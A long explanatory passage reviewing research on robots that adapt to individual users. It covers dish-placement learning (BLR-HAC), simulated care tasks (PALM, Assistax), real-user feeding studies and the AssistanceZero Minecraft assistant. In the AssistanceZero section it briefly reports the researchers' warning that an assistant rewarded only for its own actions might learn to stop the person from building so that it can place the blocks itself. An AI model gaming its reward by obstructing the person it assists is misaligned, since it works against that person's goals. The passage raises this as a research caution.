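Newman and colleagues next let the systems adapt to each test person over 20 loads. They compared BLR-HAC with a linear model that started from scratch and with a transformer that they updated with five gradient steps between loads.

BLR-HAC and the transformer both started well ahead of the linear model, and the gap was wider in the larger environments. They then improved to similar levels. In the larger environments, the linear model hadn't caught up after 20 loads. In this test, updates that took little compute therefore matched full retraining, provided that they started from a good matrix.

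The linear model's slow progress is surprising at first, because by the end of the first load the person has shown it where every object goes. If each object had one fixed place, the model should make almost no mistakes in the second load.

This is probably because each place holds only one object. If the person's favourite place for the blue bowl is taken, they have to put it in the next-best one. The right place for the bowl then depends on which objects the person picked earlier, so the robot has to learn a ranking of places for every object. With 25 places, the robot has much more to learn from each person, and starting with a matrix that already has most of the ranking right avoids many corrections.

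If the robot considers only free places, a correction compares two available places, and the rule correctly favours the one the person chose. If the robot can also choose filled places, the rule may lower the number for the person's favourite place just because it was full that time.

### What the cheap updates save

One BLR-HAC update takes about 2 × objects × places arithmetic operations, which is 50 in the smallest environment and 1,250 in the largest. Newman and colleagues measured about 400 million operations for updating the transformer, 320,000 times as many as BLR-HAC uses with 25 objects. Once a matrix is available, choosing where to put an object takes about as much computation with either method.

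The aim of using updates that need little computation is *collaborative fluency*, which *Evaluating Fluency* defines as the coordinated meshing of joint activities in a well-synchronized team. Newman and colleagues focus on robot idle time, the time a robot spends standing still during the task. A robot that has to retrain a large network after every correction may keep the person waiting with the next dish in hand.

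The person's waiting time probably matters more than the robot's. In *Physiological Indicators of Fluency and Engagement during Sequential and Simultaneous Modes* (2023), 24 people sorted materials with a robot. They found the work more fluent and engaging when they and the robot worked at the same time than when they took turns, mainly because they spent less time idle. When people watched videos of a simulated person and robot taking turns, how fluent the work seemed was also related to the person's idle time but not the robot's. In the dish task, the two idle times are closely linked because the person can't hand over the next dish until the robot is ready.

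Newman and colleagues counted operations but didn't measure how long anyone waited. A processor that performs ten billion operations per second would finish an update of 400 million operations in 0.04 seconds and five such updates in 0.2 seconds, a delay few people would notice. The transformer in their test also updated between loads, when the person wasn't waiting for a placement. The saving would matter much more with a larger network. If each update needed a thousand times as much computation, it would take 40 seconds on the same processor, which is too long to wait after each dish.

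*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) presents APOLLO, a newer system in which a small model of one user's preferences chooses where things go and a large language model helps only when the small one is uncertain. APOLLO can also leave an object alone if it judges that the user wouldn't want it placed in that environment, whereas BLR-HAC has to place every object the person picks, even when it is unsure.

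### After the preference changes

To test a preference switch, Newman and colleagues replaced the simulated person's preference with a different random one after ten loads. All three systems became less accurate, but BLR-HAC's accuracy fell least in every environment. With 5 or 10 objects, it then kept up with the transformer.

With 25 objects, BLR-HAC was still the most accurate right after the switch, but the transformer recovered faster. BLR-HAC improved at about the same rate as the linear model that started from scratch. The paper's introduction states that BLR-HAC performs about as well as the retrained transformer even when preferences change, but the results section describes the support as "mixed", which is more accurate.

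Newman and colleagues think the transformer made better use of the extra data in the 25-object environment. A more specific reason may be that each correction changes only two of BLR-HAC's 625 numbers, so the robot has to unlearn the old preference one object at a time, while updating the transformer can change the whole matrix at once. Because the simulated people come from four clusters, a few corrections may be enough to show which cluster the new preference resembles, and the transformer can then adjust its guesses for the other objects too.

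BLR-HAC's own transformer learned about the same clusters in training, but this knowledge doesn't help after the switch unless the system runs the transformer again. The system could do so after a series of unexpected corrections and start again from a new matrix, but Newman and colleagues didn't test this. It would take more computation than a linear update, though far less than retraining the network, and the robot would need a way to distinguish a new preference from a few slips.

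### From simulated people to real ones

All these results come from simulated people who correct every mistake immediately and never move an object to the wrong place. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that having only this one, error-free kind of correction makes learning easier. A real person might ignore a small mistake, complain about it without moving the object, or put the object down somewhere while looking for a better place.

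The simulation also doesn't show how well BLR-HAC works for people with unusual preferences. Newman and colleagues write that it starts out better than the shallow linear model on test data far from the training distribution, but they describe only one population of preferences in the experiment. Although the test partners were held out from training, nothing in the design clearly placed them outside the training distribution.

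Newman finished the thesis in September 2024, leaving trials with a real robot and real users for future work. Newman also raises two problems that such trials would have to address. Two people in one household may want the same dishwasher loaded differently, and the robot can't satisfy both. A person's behaviour in the moment may also conflict with their broader values, as when someone who wants to be safe rides a motorcycle without a helmet. A robot that learns only from behaviour during the task will tend to follow the behaviour rather than the value.

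The same group did collect preferences from real people for a different system, *DegustaBot* (Newman, Gupta and colleagues, 2024). They asked 199 people to set virtual tables with their choice of plates, cups and cutlery, with 25 items of each type, and collected 995 settings. A model that processes images and text then had to predict one of a person's settings from pictures of the others. The model adapted only in context, using finished tables rather than corrections.

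With no examples, the model chose exactly the right item 3.7 per cent of the time. Random choice among 25 items of the right type would achieve 4 per cent, so the model was no better than chance at predicting which cup or plate this person would choose. Its accuracy rose to 9.0 per cent with two examples and was 8.9 per cent with four. On a scale from 0 to 1 across the image, the position error fell from 0.174 with no examples to 0.116 with two and 0.108 with four. Most of the benefit came from the first two examples. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better with the same pictures.

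In Newman's thesis, copying one of a person's own earlier settings came within 0.10 of the target arrangement 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for borrowing a setting from the most similar other participant. The best vision-based method reached 66.6 per cent, and other people who tried the task reached 66.9 per cent. Copying had the advantage of exact positions, which the models had to read from pictures. Even so, participants' settings were much closer to their own earlier ones than to those of their nearest match, at least within a 20-minute session, so a household robot that only remembered where things went last time would have a good start.

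Kotapati, Gao and Lin (2026) also tested corrections on a physical robot in *Pack It My Way*. Twelve people showed a robot arm where to put an object in a container that already held two others. After the robot's first attempt, each participant corrected it once by speaking to a voice system and once by guiding a remote expert who moved the arm. The robot stored each correction as a direction and a distance from the objects already in the container. The researchers then rearranged those two objects, and the robot placed the third again using what it had stored.

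The outcome depended on the kind of preference. When participants wanted to protect a fragile object from a heavy one, placement quality did not change significantly after the rearrangement. When they wanted the objects packed tightly or loosely, the quality score rose, but Kotapati and colleagues attribute this to the new layout rather than further learning. When they wanted related objects together, quality fell significantly after spoken corrections. An instruction such as "Group it with Object 2" describes a relationship, but the robot had reduced it to a fixed offset, which could leave the object too close to an unrelated one after the rearrangement.

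This is a physical version of the problem with the blue cup. What the robot can learn from one correction depends on how it represents the correction, and a representation that works for one preference can fail for another. With only 12 participants, the lack of a significant change in the fragile-object task is weak evidence that nothing got worse. The robot also never tried the rearranged container without a correction, so we can't tell how much the correction improved on a first guess there.

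*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) tests typed corrections, which BLR-HAC can't use. Participants watched a simulated robot arm and typed corrections to make it follow a given preference, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. They rated the new system, FLEX, above the alternatives on all five measures. The researchers then combined the participants' corrections with expert demonstrations on a physical arm, and FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. Participants worded the corrections themselves, but the researchers chose the preferences in advance so that they would know the right answer.

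## Simulated care robots meeting unfamiliar bodies and preferences

A care robot often gets no correction as clear as someone moving a dish to another shelf. A person with an itch may be unable to guide the robot's hand to the right spot, so the robot has to infer what they want from smaller signs, such as a turn of the forearm. It also has to learn what their body can do, because two people with the same itch will move differently if one has a much weaker arm.

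*Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) presents PALM (Prediction-based Assistive Latent eMbedding), a system that adapts to a new person by learning to predict how they will move next. He and colleagues tested it on simulated people, partly in scenes adapted from Assistive Gym, a simulator for physical care tasks that Erickson and colleagues presented in 2020. Assistax, a much faster successor to Assistive Gym with hundreds of ready-made simulated patients, was released in 2025 and revised in 2026.

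### Summarizing a person in four numbers

PALM has three neural networks. An encoder compresses data from the last four time steps, including the robot's observations and the person's movements, into four numbers, called z. A policy chooses the robot's next action from z and the current observation. A decoder uses z to predict the person's next movement. He and colleagues define a movement as a change in the position of the person's body, which outside sensors can track, so the robot doesn't need information about what the person's muscles are doing.

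The encoder and decoder learn by reducing this loss:

L = ‖D(z) − a‖² + c × KL(E ‖ N)

In the first term, D(z) is the predicted movement and a is the movement the person then makes. If the decoder predicts that a hand will move 2 cm to the right, but the hand moves 1 cm right and 1 cm up, the squared error is (2 − 1)² + (0 − 1)² = 2. To keep this error small, z has to capture whatever makes people move differently. Someone with an itch near the wrist turns their arm differently from someone with an itch near the elbow, so the encoder learns to give them different values of z, even though this loss doesn't include the itch's location.

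The second term keeps the values of z close together. For each of the four numbers, the encoder outputs a normal distribution E with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The KL divergence measures how far E is from N, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one number it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is 0 if the two distributions match and 2 if μ = 2 and σ = 1. With c = 0.1, a mean of 2 would add 0.2 to the loss. Without this term, the encoder could place the training people far apart, and someone new might fall in a gap between them, where the policy has had no training.

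During training, the policy also learns from reward and from copying an expert robot that trained with the same simulated person. He et al. found the copying essential for the itch task. With a new person, the robot has neither the reward nor the expert.

### Why predicting movements works without a reward

To adapt to someone new, PALM runs 25 episodes with them and records what they do. It then takes one to five gradient steps on the same loss and keeps the version with the lowest loss. Each prediction is checked against the person's actual movement one time step later, so nobody has to score or correct the robot.

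He and colleagues compared PALM with two earlier methods, LILI and RILI, that also summarize a partner in a few numbers. RILI learns its summary by predicting the reward, and LILI by predicting both the reward and the robot's next observation. Updating either for a new person in the same way would require comparing the predicted reward with the actual one. In the itch task, the reward depends on where the itch is, so the robot could calculate the actual reward only if it already had the location it was trying to find.

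This rules out test-time updates for RILI, but LILI could in principle update using only its predictions of the next observation, which the robot does see. He and colleagues didn't test this. They also suspect that reward is a poor guide to what a person is like because it is ambiguous. For example, a robot that scratches the wrong place gets a low reward no matter where the itch is.

However, better predictions do not guarantee better help, because the updates change the encoder and decoder but not the policy. If the decoder improves while z stays the same, the robot predicts the person better but treats them exactly as before. If z changes, the robot helps more only if the policy responds well to the new values. The method also depends on people moving in ways that reflect what they want, so it would learn little from someone who can barely move.

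### Unfamiliar people from a missing quarter

In the first test, a simple reaching task on a flat surface, a two-segment robot arm had to push a simulated person, represented by a point, towards a target that only the person knew. When the robot made contact, the person pushed at a right angle to the target's direction, with a strength that varied from person to person. The robot could therefore work out the direction only by touching the person and interpreting the push. He and colleagues trained the robot with 36 simulated people whose targets lay in three quarters of the circle, and tested it with 12 whose targets lay in the remaining quarter.

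In the itch task, a robot arm on a wheelchair had to scratch a spot that it couldn't see. The simulated person could move only the right arm and upper chest. To create these people, He and colleagues trained person and robot together to earn the same reward, but penalized the person for effort. A larger penalty produced people who moved less. The researchers divided the surface of the person's arm into four equal parts, used itches in three for training, and kept the fourth for testing.

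This test had three versions. In the first, the itches lay along a line, and in the second they could be anywhere on the arm. The third also included people with three levels of activity. These levels made the population more varied, but the test people differed from the training people in where they itched. The study therefore doesn't show how well PALM would work for someone much weaker than anyone in training.

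The scores below are rewards, scaled so that 1 matches an oracle robot that knows the hidden information. The plain recurrent network has memory but isn't separately trained to predict movements. The ± figures are standard deviations over three training runs.

| Test | PALM, familiar people | Plain recurrent network, unfamiliar people | PALM before updates, unfamiliar people | PALM after updates, unfamiliar people |
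|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.38 ± 0.10 | 0.43 ± 0.13 |
| Itch along a line | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.48 ± 0.08 | 0.51 ± 0.08 |
| Itch anywhere on the arm | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.49 ± 0.02 | 0.50 ± 0.02 |
| Itch, three activity levels | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 ± 0.01 | 0.29 ± 0.02 |

PALM did better than the plain network with unfamiliar people in every test, although its 0.11 lead on the reaching task is about the size of the variation between training runs. Good scores with familiar people didn't predict good scores with unfamiliar ones. When itches could be anywhere on the arm, another way of building the summary scored 0.70 with familiar people, compared with PALM's 0.58, but only 0.31 with unfamiliar people.

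### How much the updates added

The test-time updates raised the score by 0.05 in reaching and by 0.03, 0.01 and 0.03 in the itch tests. In reaching, PALM's score had fallen by 0.34 with unfamiliar people, so the updates recovered about 15 per cent of the loss. They recovered about 11 per cent in the first two itch tests and nearly 40 per cent in the third, where the loss was smaller.

Most of these gains are smaller than the variation between training runs, but they could still be real. If one run produces a better robot than another, that robot will probably be better both before and after the updates, so the useful figure is the change within each run, which He and colleagues don't report. All four averages rose, which is encouraging, but three training runs are too few to settle whether a gain of 0.01 is real.

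The scores before the updates already include some adaptation, since z changes with the person's latest movements while the parameters stay fixed. Comparing scores before and after the updates therefore shows what changing the parameters adds to in-context adaptation. Other design choices affected the scores more. When He and colleagues trained the encoder first and froze it before training the policy, the scores with unfamiliar people fell to between 0.11 and 0.24.

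In the hardest itch test, most of PALM's shortfall was already present with familiar people. It scored 0.34 with them, which was 0.66 below the oracle, and another 0.08 lower with unfamiliar people. Adaptation that only raised scores for unfamiliar people to the familiar level would recover just that 0.08. A better policy for familiar people would help more.

The updates also require data from 25 episodes in which the unadapted robot assists the new person. Collecting these data took 150 seconds in simulation, but a real patient would have to sit through 25 attempts, many of them poor, before the first update. BLR-HAC, the dish-placing system, updates after every correction, but those corrections supply the answer directly, while PALM has to infer it from indirect evidence in movements.

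In a test of washing part of a person's forearm, PALM again did better with unfamiliar people than the other methods, but by less than in the itch task. He and colleagues think this is because the simulated person can turn their forearm to bring the dirty patch to the robot, so a robot that just stays in contact with the arm can do fairly well. Adapting to a partner helps a robot less when the partner can compensate for its mistakes.

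### Assistax and its population of patients

Hinckeldey and colleagues built Assistax to make such experiments much faster. The 2026 version simulates five tasks: scratching an itch, brushing teeth, feeding, washing an arm, and lifting a weak arm into place. A typical training run takes about 20 minutes, compared with roughly 8.3 hours in Assistive Gym, though the two setups differ in more than simulator speed. For each task, the researchers trained robots together with 630 simulated people, then kept only the people, who vary in arm strength, range of movement and preferences.

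The preferences concern how the robot does the task. Each person prefers certain ranges of contact force and speed, and dislikes repeated new contacts, so a robot is penalized for poking instead of keeping steady contact. Each person also has a weight for each of these preferences. Preferences make up half of the maximum score in scratching and washing, and about 29 per cent in the other three tasks.

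For force and speed, the robot gets the full preference reward, 1 before weighting, inside the preferred range. Outside it, the reward is

exp(−(x − m)² / (2w²))

where x is the robot's force or speed, m is the middle of the range, and w is half its width. Someone who likes a force between 1.5 and 3.5 newtons has m = 2.5 and w = 1, so a robot that presses with 3 newtons gets the full reward. Someone who likes 1 to 2 newtons has m = 1.5 and w = 0.5, and the same pressure earns exp(−4.5), or about 0.01. In the scratching task, 3 newtons is also the force that earns the most task reward. With this second person, the robot therefore has to give up some task reward to be gentle enough.

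Hinckeldey and colleagues then tested the robots with new people. They deliberately made the test hard by training each robot with only the five people who cared most about speed and testing it with the other 625. This training gave the robots little reward for learning about force or repeated contact. They could still do the basic tasks for new people, but not in the way those people wanted. Their scores were clearly lower with the new people in all five tasks, and almost all of the difference came from the preference part of the reward.

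The gap shrank considerably when the researchers trained robots with more people or drew the training and test people at random from the same population, but they don't give figures for these easier conditions. In an earlier, three-task version of Assistax from 2025, Hinckeldey and colleagues found no real difference between familiar and unfamiliar partners. The 434 simulated people in that version differed in disability and in the algorithm that trained them, but not in preferences, and the robots trained with a random half of them.

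The 2026 version changed both the people and the split, so comparing the two versions can't show how much of the new gap comes from preferences alone. The gap is smaller under random sampling, which suggests that choosing five similar training partners contributed a lot to it. Training with a wider range of partners can shrink this kind of gap, but not the 60 per cent limit in the bowl example.

Some differences between partners are unrelated to stated preferences. When the researchers paired robots with simulated people from different training teams, one simulated person in the tooth-brushing task did well only with the robot it had trained with. Two partners who learn together can settle on habits that don't work with other partners.

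### Acting on a preference the robot already has

Hinckeldey and colleagues attribute the gap to "poor adaptation to new preferences", but the robots probably didn't have to work out what each person wanted. When preference rewards are on, Assistax includes seven numbers giving the simulated person's preferred ranges and weights in both the robot's and that person's observations. The test with unfamiliar people used preference rewards, and the researchers describe no exception for it.

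If the robots did receive these numbers, their input included a new person's preference for a force between 1 and 2 newtons, and they still used the wrong force. With only five training people, a network gets only five versions of the seven numbers. It can do well in training by ignoring them, or by using them to identify the five people, without learning what each number means. Asking a patient about their preferences wouldn't fix this, because the robot wouldn't have learned to use the answer.

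The robots in this test also couldn't adapt in the sense used for PALM, because they had no memory of earlier steps and their parameters stayed fixed. The experiment therefore measures zero-shot performance when the preference is known. A robot with a memory might do better, for example by detecting how a person reacts to its touch, but the experiment didn't test this.

Researchers could check this by hiding the seven numbers from the robot or replacing them with another person's. If the scores with unfamiliar people stayed the same, the robots were not using the numbers. Hiding the numbers throughout training and testing would make Assistax test whether robots can infer preferences, which is much closer to the problem He and colleagues studied.

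In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024) hid the simulated person's preferences from the robot. In Assistive Gym, the person's reward included penalties for spilled food and unwanted force, while the robot received only the reward for completing the task. One part of their system predicted how the person would move, and another estimated how much the person cared about each penalty. In a feeding task, the person's reward averaged 118.7 across four sets of preferences, compared with 109.1 for a standard learning algorithm that also had no access to the preferences.

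Nearly all of this gain came from predicting movements, as the robot reached 118.2 without estimating preferences. Adding the estimate barely changed the total, though it cut the average penalty for spilling from 2.9 to 0.7. The robot learned its estimates while training with the same simulated person, which took about 12 hours for the feeding task. Qin and colleagues therefore show that a robot can learn hidden preferences from behaviour, but not that it can do so quickly with someone new.

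### What simulated patients leave out

Simulated patients are more cooperative than real ones. In both PALM and Assistax, researchers trained the simulated patients with a robot to earn a shared reward, so the patients move in ways that help a robot succeed. A real patient may pull away because the robot is frightening, or move because of a spasm. A robot that treats every movement as a sign of what the patient wants could learn the wrong lesson from both. He et al. acknowledge that generating realistic human movement remains an unsolved problem, and Hinckeldey et al. acknowledge that their simulated people don't capture the full complexity of human behaviour.

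Assistax also simplifies bodies, building people out of rigid shapes such as capsules because simulating soft bodies would slow it down too much. A force of 3 newtons therefore has the same effect on healthy skin as on a bruise. The robot receives the positions of the person's joints in PALM's itch task, and the person's exact joint angles and the exact distance to the target in Assistax. A real robot would have to estimate these, often while a sleeve or blanket covers the arm.

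Safety is a bigger concern when a robot changes its behaviour while touching someone. He et al. note that PALM works best with people similar to those in training and has no safe policy to fall back on for someone very different. A low average score also doesn't show whether a robot gently scratched the wrong place or pressed too hard.

### What real users have tested

In a direct test, the same patients would use both a fixed robot and an adapting one, over enough sessions to see whether the adapting one improves. So far, each study with real people has covered only part of this.

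*Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) came close with a system for robots, including one that feeds people. The robot first works out which plans are safe and physically possible, then learns which of these the user likes. For example, it sometimes asks whether its arm is blocking the user's view, and learns from the answers how much blocking this person will accept. While learning, it can try only options that meet the safety rules, which addresses one of PALM's weaknesses.

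In a web study, 60 people significantly preferred the system's choices to those of a version that didn't personalize. These were real people's preferences, but the participants weren't being fed by a robot. Silver and colleagues also used a physical feeding robot in a demonstration of five meals, four of them simulated. By the fifth, the robot moved the plate to keep the user's view clear and chose ketchup based on what it had learned. The demonstration shows that the method can run on a real robot, but not how much patients would gain from it.

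*GRACE* (Liu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) personalizes assistance before the task begins. Occupational therapists already score how well patients can use their arms, and GRACE uses these scores to predict which positions a person can reach. A robot helping someone dress could then hold the sleeve within their reach and let them do part of the movement themselves. If a person's scores are already on file, this improves the robot's first guess without extra effort, but old scores don't reflect whether an arm is more tired than usual that day.

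The system learned from 11 people aged 20 to 30 who wore resistance bands that imitated different limits on movement. An occupational therapist who worked with the team judged these imitated limits close to those of real patients. In a study with people and a physical robot, Liu and colleagues found that the system's predictions allowed a flexible trade-off between completing the task and letting users act for themselves.

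In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) compared three ways of finding out how ten adults with paralysis wanted a robot to behave, using videos of it helping to prepare a meal. A questionnaire took about 4 minutes, and commenting freely in speech or text took about 6. Choosing between pairs of robot behaviours was far slower. Participants had completed only about 41 of the 153 comparisons needed for full coverage when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes.

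Participants found free comments less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, even though commenting took longer. Language models then turned the comments into rules, such as slowing down when approaching the user. Occupational therapists judged the rules safe and faithful to what the participants wanted. Shankar and colleagues provide good evidence that patients can express preferences without much effort. But the participants were reacting to videos, so the study can't show whether they would like living with a robot that followed the rules.

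Feeding robots have come closer to everyday use. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes FEAST, a system used in people's homes that lets users change the robot's behaviour by speech or text. An occupational therapist who had never used it also personalized it. These tests show that people can adjust such a robot themselves, which is different from the robot learning from their behaviour.

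*WAFFLE* (2025) uses the person's behaviour, measured by wearable sensors, to decide when to offer the next bite. In a study with 15 people without motor impairments, the researchers compared it with feeding at fixed intervals and with waiting for an open mouth. They then tested it on a different robot with two people who had motor impairments, and report strong performance. The system responds to the current user's signals using timing it learned in advance from 14 other people.

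A robot that responds to its user can help less than a fixed support. In *Human-in-the-Loop Myoelectric Pattern Recognition Control of an Arm-Support Robot to Improve Reaching*, stroke survivors used a robot that raised or lowered its support for their arm according to electrical signals from their muscles. They reached further with it than with no support, but a fixed table worked better than the version of the robot that controlled the arm's position. The researchers think this is because people could press against the table in a way that helped straighten the elbow. The same muscle activity made the robot lower the arm.

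Patients may also change their behaviour because the robot adapts. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (2009) describes a robot that learned how much help each stroke patient needed to lift an arm. The patients let it do most of the work. The researchers then made the robot gradually reduce its force whenever the patient's movement was accurate enough. Patients put in more effort, and their movements became only slightly less accurate. Tests with the simulated people in PALM and Assistax can't detect this problem, because those people's policies stay fixed during testing.

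## A Minecraft assistant that infers the plan while the person builds

PALM needed 25 episodes with a new person before its first parameter update. AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant built by Laidlaw and colleagues, never updates its parameters to adapt to someone new. It has to infer the person's plan within a single episode from the blocks they place and break, and starts the next house with the same initial prediction of the plan.

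### The building game

The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. The person and the assistant can each move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. That comes to more than 20,000 actions, but only a small share are possible at any moment. An episode can last 1,500 steps.

The person sees the goal house as a transparent blueprint laid over the game. The assistant sees the same world without the blueprint. It also sees which player last changed each place, so a hole the person made looks different from a place nobody has touched.

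The hidden preference θ is the goal house, one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. No program could store a separate probability for each house, but real houses have a structure that a network can learn. The houses come from CraftAssist, a collection researchers made by asking people to build any house they liked in Minecraft. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank the larger ones to fit the grid and kept some of the houses for testing.

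The reward depends on the edit distance d(s, θ), the smallest number of place and break actions needed to turn the current world s into the goal house θ. A move from s to s′ earns d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ), so a correct placement or break earns 1 and an incorrect one earns −1.

Suppose the assistant could break a block that either belongs in the house or should be air. If p is the probability that it should be air, the expected immediate reward for breaking it is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only if p is above one half. The assistant can do some useful work while knowing very little about the plan, such as digging out the inside of a foundation once the person has outlined it. Final decorations require much more specific information.

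### Ordinary reinforcement learning

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard algorithm that tries out actions and makes the more rewarding ones more likely. It easily learned to build a house when it could see the goal, but when the goal was hidden, the assistant it trained built 0.0 per cent of the house.

An untrained assistant's placements are usually wrong. If one in ten is right, the average reward is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 per placement, while standing still earns 0. The assistant therefore learns early in PPO training that building loses points, and once it stops building, it gets no further evidence about when building would earn points. Even a sensible guess about a hidden house will sometimes lose a point, and the shared reward adds noise because much of it depends on what the person does.

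Laidlaw and colleagues tried several ways to improve PPO's performance. The assistant built 2.2 per cent of the house when they removed its memory, 3.5 per cent when they also rewarded it only for its own actions, and 7.2 per cent when they added a training signal for choosing the right type of block. They warn that rewarding only the assistant's own actions could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

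They believe PPO fails because it has to use the same noisy reward to learn how to predict the house and, at the same time, how to act on the prediction. Adding a separate training signal for predicting the house didn't solve the problem. With that signal, the best PPO assistant's share of the building fell from 7.2 to 2.8 per cent.

### Four outputs and a tree search

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go at a superhuman level by using a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can look ahead because it has the rules. But in the building game, the next state depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on a house the assistant can't see.

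AssistanceZero fills these gaps with predictions. Its network takes in the history of the episode and has four outputs. The first gives a probability for each action the assistant might take, and the second estimates the total reward still to come. The third gives the probability of each block type at every place in the finished house, and the fourth predicts the person's next action.

During training, the assistant runs 100 simulations before each action. A simulation starts from the current history h and picks the assistant action a with the highest value of

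Q(h, a) + c × π(a | h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

Here Q is the average return from a in the simulations so far, and π is the probability of a from the network's action output. N(h) is the number of earlier choices made at h, N(h, a) is how many of those were a, and c sets the weight of the second term. This term favours actions to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. With c = 1 and 16 earlier choices, the term is 0.4 for an untried action with a probability of 0.1, compared with 0.25 for an action with a probability of 0.5 that the search has tried seven times.

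The search then draws a human action from the predicted probabilities, works out the resulting world, and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted houses. It repeats this until it reaches a situation it hasn't examined before, where it uses the network's estimate of the reward still to come. It adds the result to the averages for the actions that led there. After 100 simulations, the assistant favours the actions the search tried most often.

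The network's action output is trained to match these search results, its reward estimate to match the rewards that followed, and its prediction of the person's actions to match what the person did. The house prediction is trained on the true house, which is known during training because the researchers' program chose it. A further term in the loss penalises house predictions that move too far from earlier ones, since they otherwise tended to overfit to the most recent houses. Without this term, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25.2 to 18.1 per cent, though the margins of error overlap.

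AssistanceZero built 27.0 per cent of the house when working with the same simulated builder that PPO had failed to help. The builder needed 158 place and break actions, compared with 200 when working alone.

### Where the adaptation happens

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested AssistanceZero without the search, using the network's action output to choose each action directly. The assistant built 27.3 per cent of the house, and the builder still needed 158 actions. The search had helped during training, when the action output learned from it which actions to choose.

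The adaptation is therefore in-context and happens inside the network. The assistant doesn't need its explicit prediction of the house at this point, because only the search uses that output. Whatever the network has inferred about the plan must be in the internal activity that all four outputs share.

However, the search at test time used only 20 simulations, about as many as an older graphics card could run in real time, so a much larger search might still help.

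Removing the network's memory had a far greater effect. When the assistant was trained without recurrent layers, which carry information from one step to the next, its net contribution to the house fell from 25.2 per cent to −0.6 per cent. The figure can be negative because mistakes are subtracted. This drop is the study's best evidence that the assistant depends on the history, especially as the version without memory could still see who had last changed each place.

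This result is weaker evidence that the assistant uses its memory to learn about the person, because memory could also help in other ways, such as keeping track of its own work. The researchers also trained a new assistant without memory rather than clearing the memory of one already trained, which would be a different test.

### A program that builds like a person

Training took about 8 million steps, far too many to run with real people. Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated builder instead, and they compared eight candidates.

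Two of the simulated builders were nearly rational and learned from reward alone, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. Three learned to imitate people by predicting their next action from recordings. The recordings cover 18 episodes in which five people built houses. The person worked alone in half the episodes, and in the other half an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the blueprint.

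The last three builders used *piKL*, which combines imitation with planning. It uses tree search to find high-reward actions but takes π in the formula above from an imitation model, so the search concentrates on actions a person might take. A larger c keeps the builder closer to the imitation model.

The table compares four of the builders with real people. The imitation and piKL builders shown here used all 18 recordings.

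| Builder | Prediction error | House finished after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The prediction error is the cross entropy, measured on people building alone. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action the person took. With natural logarithms, an error of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 per cent, and an error of 12 to about 6 in a million.

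The rational builders were much too fast, and they predicted people very badly. One likely reason is that people can build a house in many equally good orders. A model that predicts one order gives almost no probability to the actions of a person who starts with a different wall. People also hesitate, wander and make mistakes, which a nearly rational builder rarely does.

The imitation model predicted single actions best but built too slowly. Its small errors seem to have added up, leading it into situations unlike those in the recordings, where it made more errors. The piKL builder predicted people's actions slightly less well but worked at close to human speed. This was partly because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the parameter c, which they set to 30. The builder finished 39 per cent of the house in three minutes with c = 10, and 21 per cent with c = 50.

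They then trained an assistant with each of the eight builders and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL builders did best overall, and those trained with rational builders did worst.

Testing the resulting assistants was a good idea, because the most realistic simulated person may not be the best one to train with. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models of drivers and six models of people handing over an object. The usual measures of resemblance to human data did not consistently identify the models that trained the best robot policies. The driving model that most closely matched real drivers' speeds, accelerations and distances had a crash rate of 63 per cent, while a simple rule-based model that matched them less closely had no crashes.

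A simulated builder should also correct mistakes when people would. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. People tended to step in when progress had stalled rather than after a single bad action, and their corrections were often worse than the best action available. If Minecraft players do the same, a wrong block they leave alone is only weak evidence that they want it there. The imitation model may have had few corrections to learn from, because its training data included only nine episodes with a helper, and that helper was an expert.

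An imperfect simulated person can still be useful for training an assistant. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports that what an assistant learned with simulated users carried over to real ones. But the real users answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, which the simulation's simple model of impatience was not designed to capture.

### Results with the simulated builder

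Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that learned by imitation, roughly as companies train coding assistants and chatbots. The *pretrained* assistant learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated episodes with the blueprint removed. The *fine-tuned* assistant started from that network and learned to imitate the expert human helper in the recordings. Each assistant worked with the piKL builder on houses the assistant had never seen.

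| Assistant | House finished | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the builder 66 actions, or 27 per cent, and slightly more of the house was finished. The imitation-trained assistants saved four or five actions.

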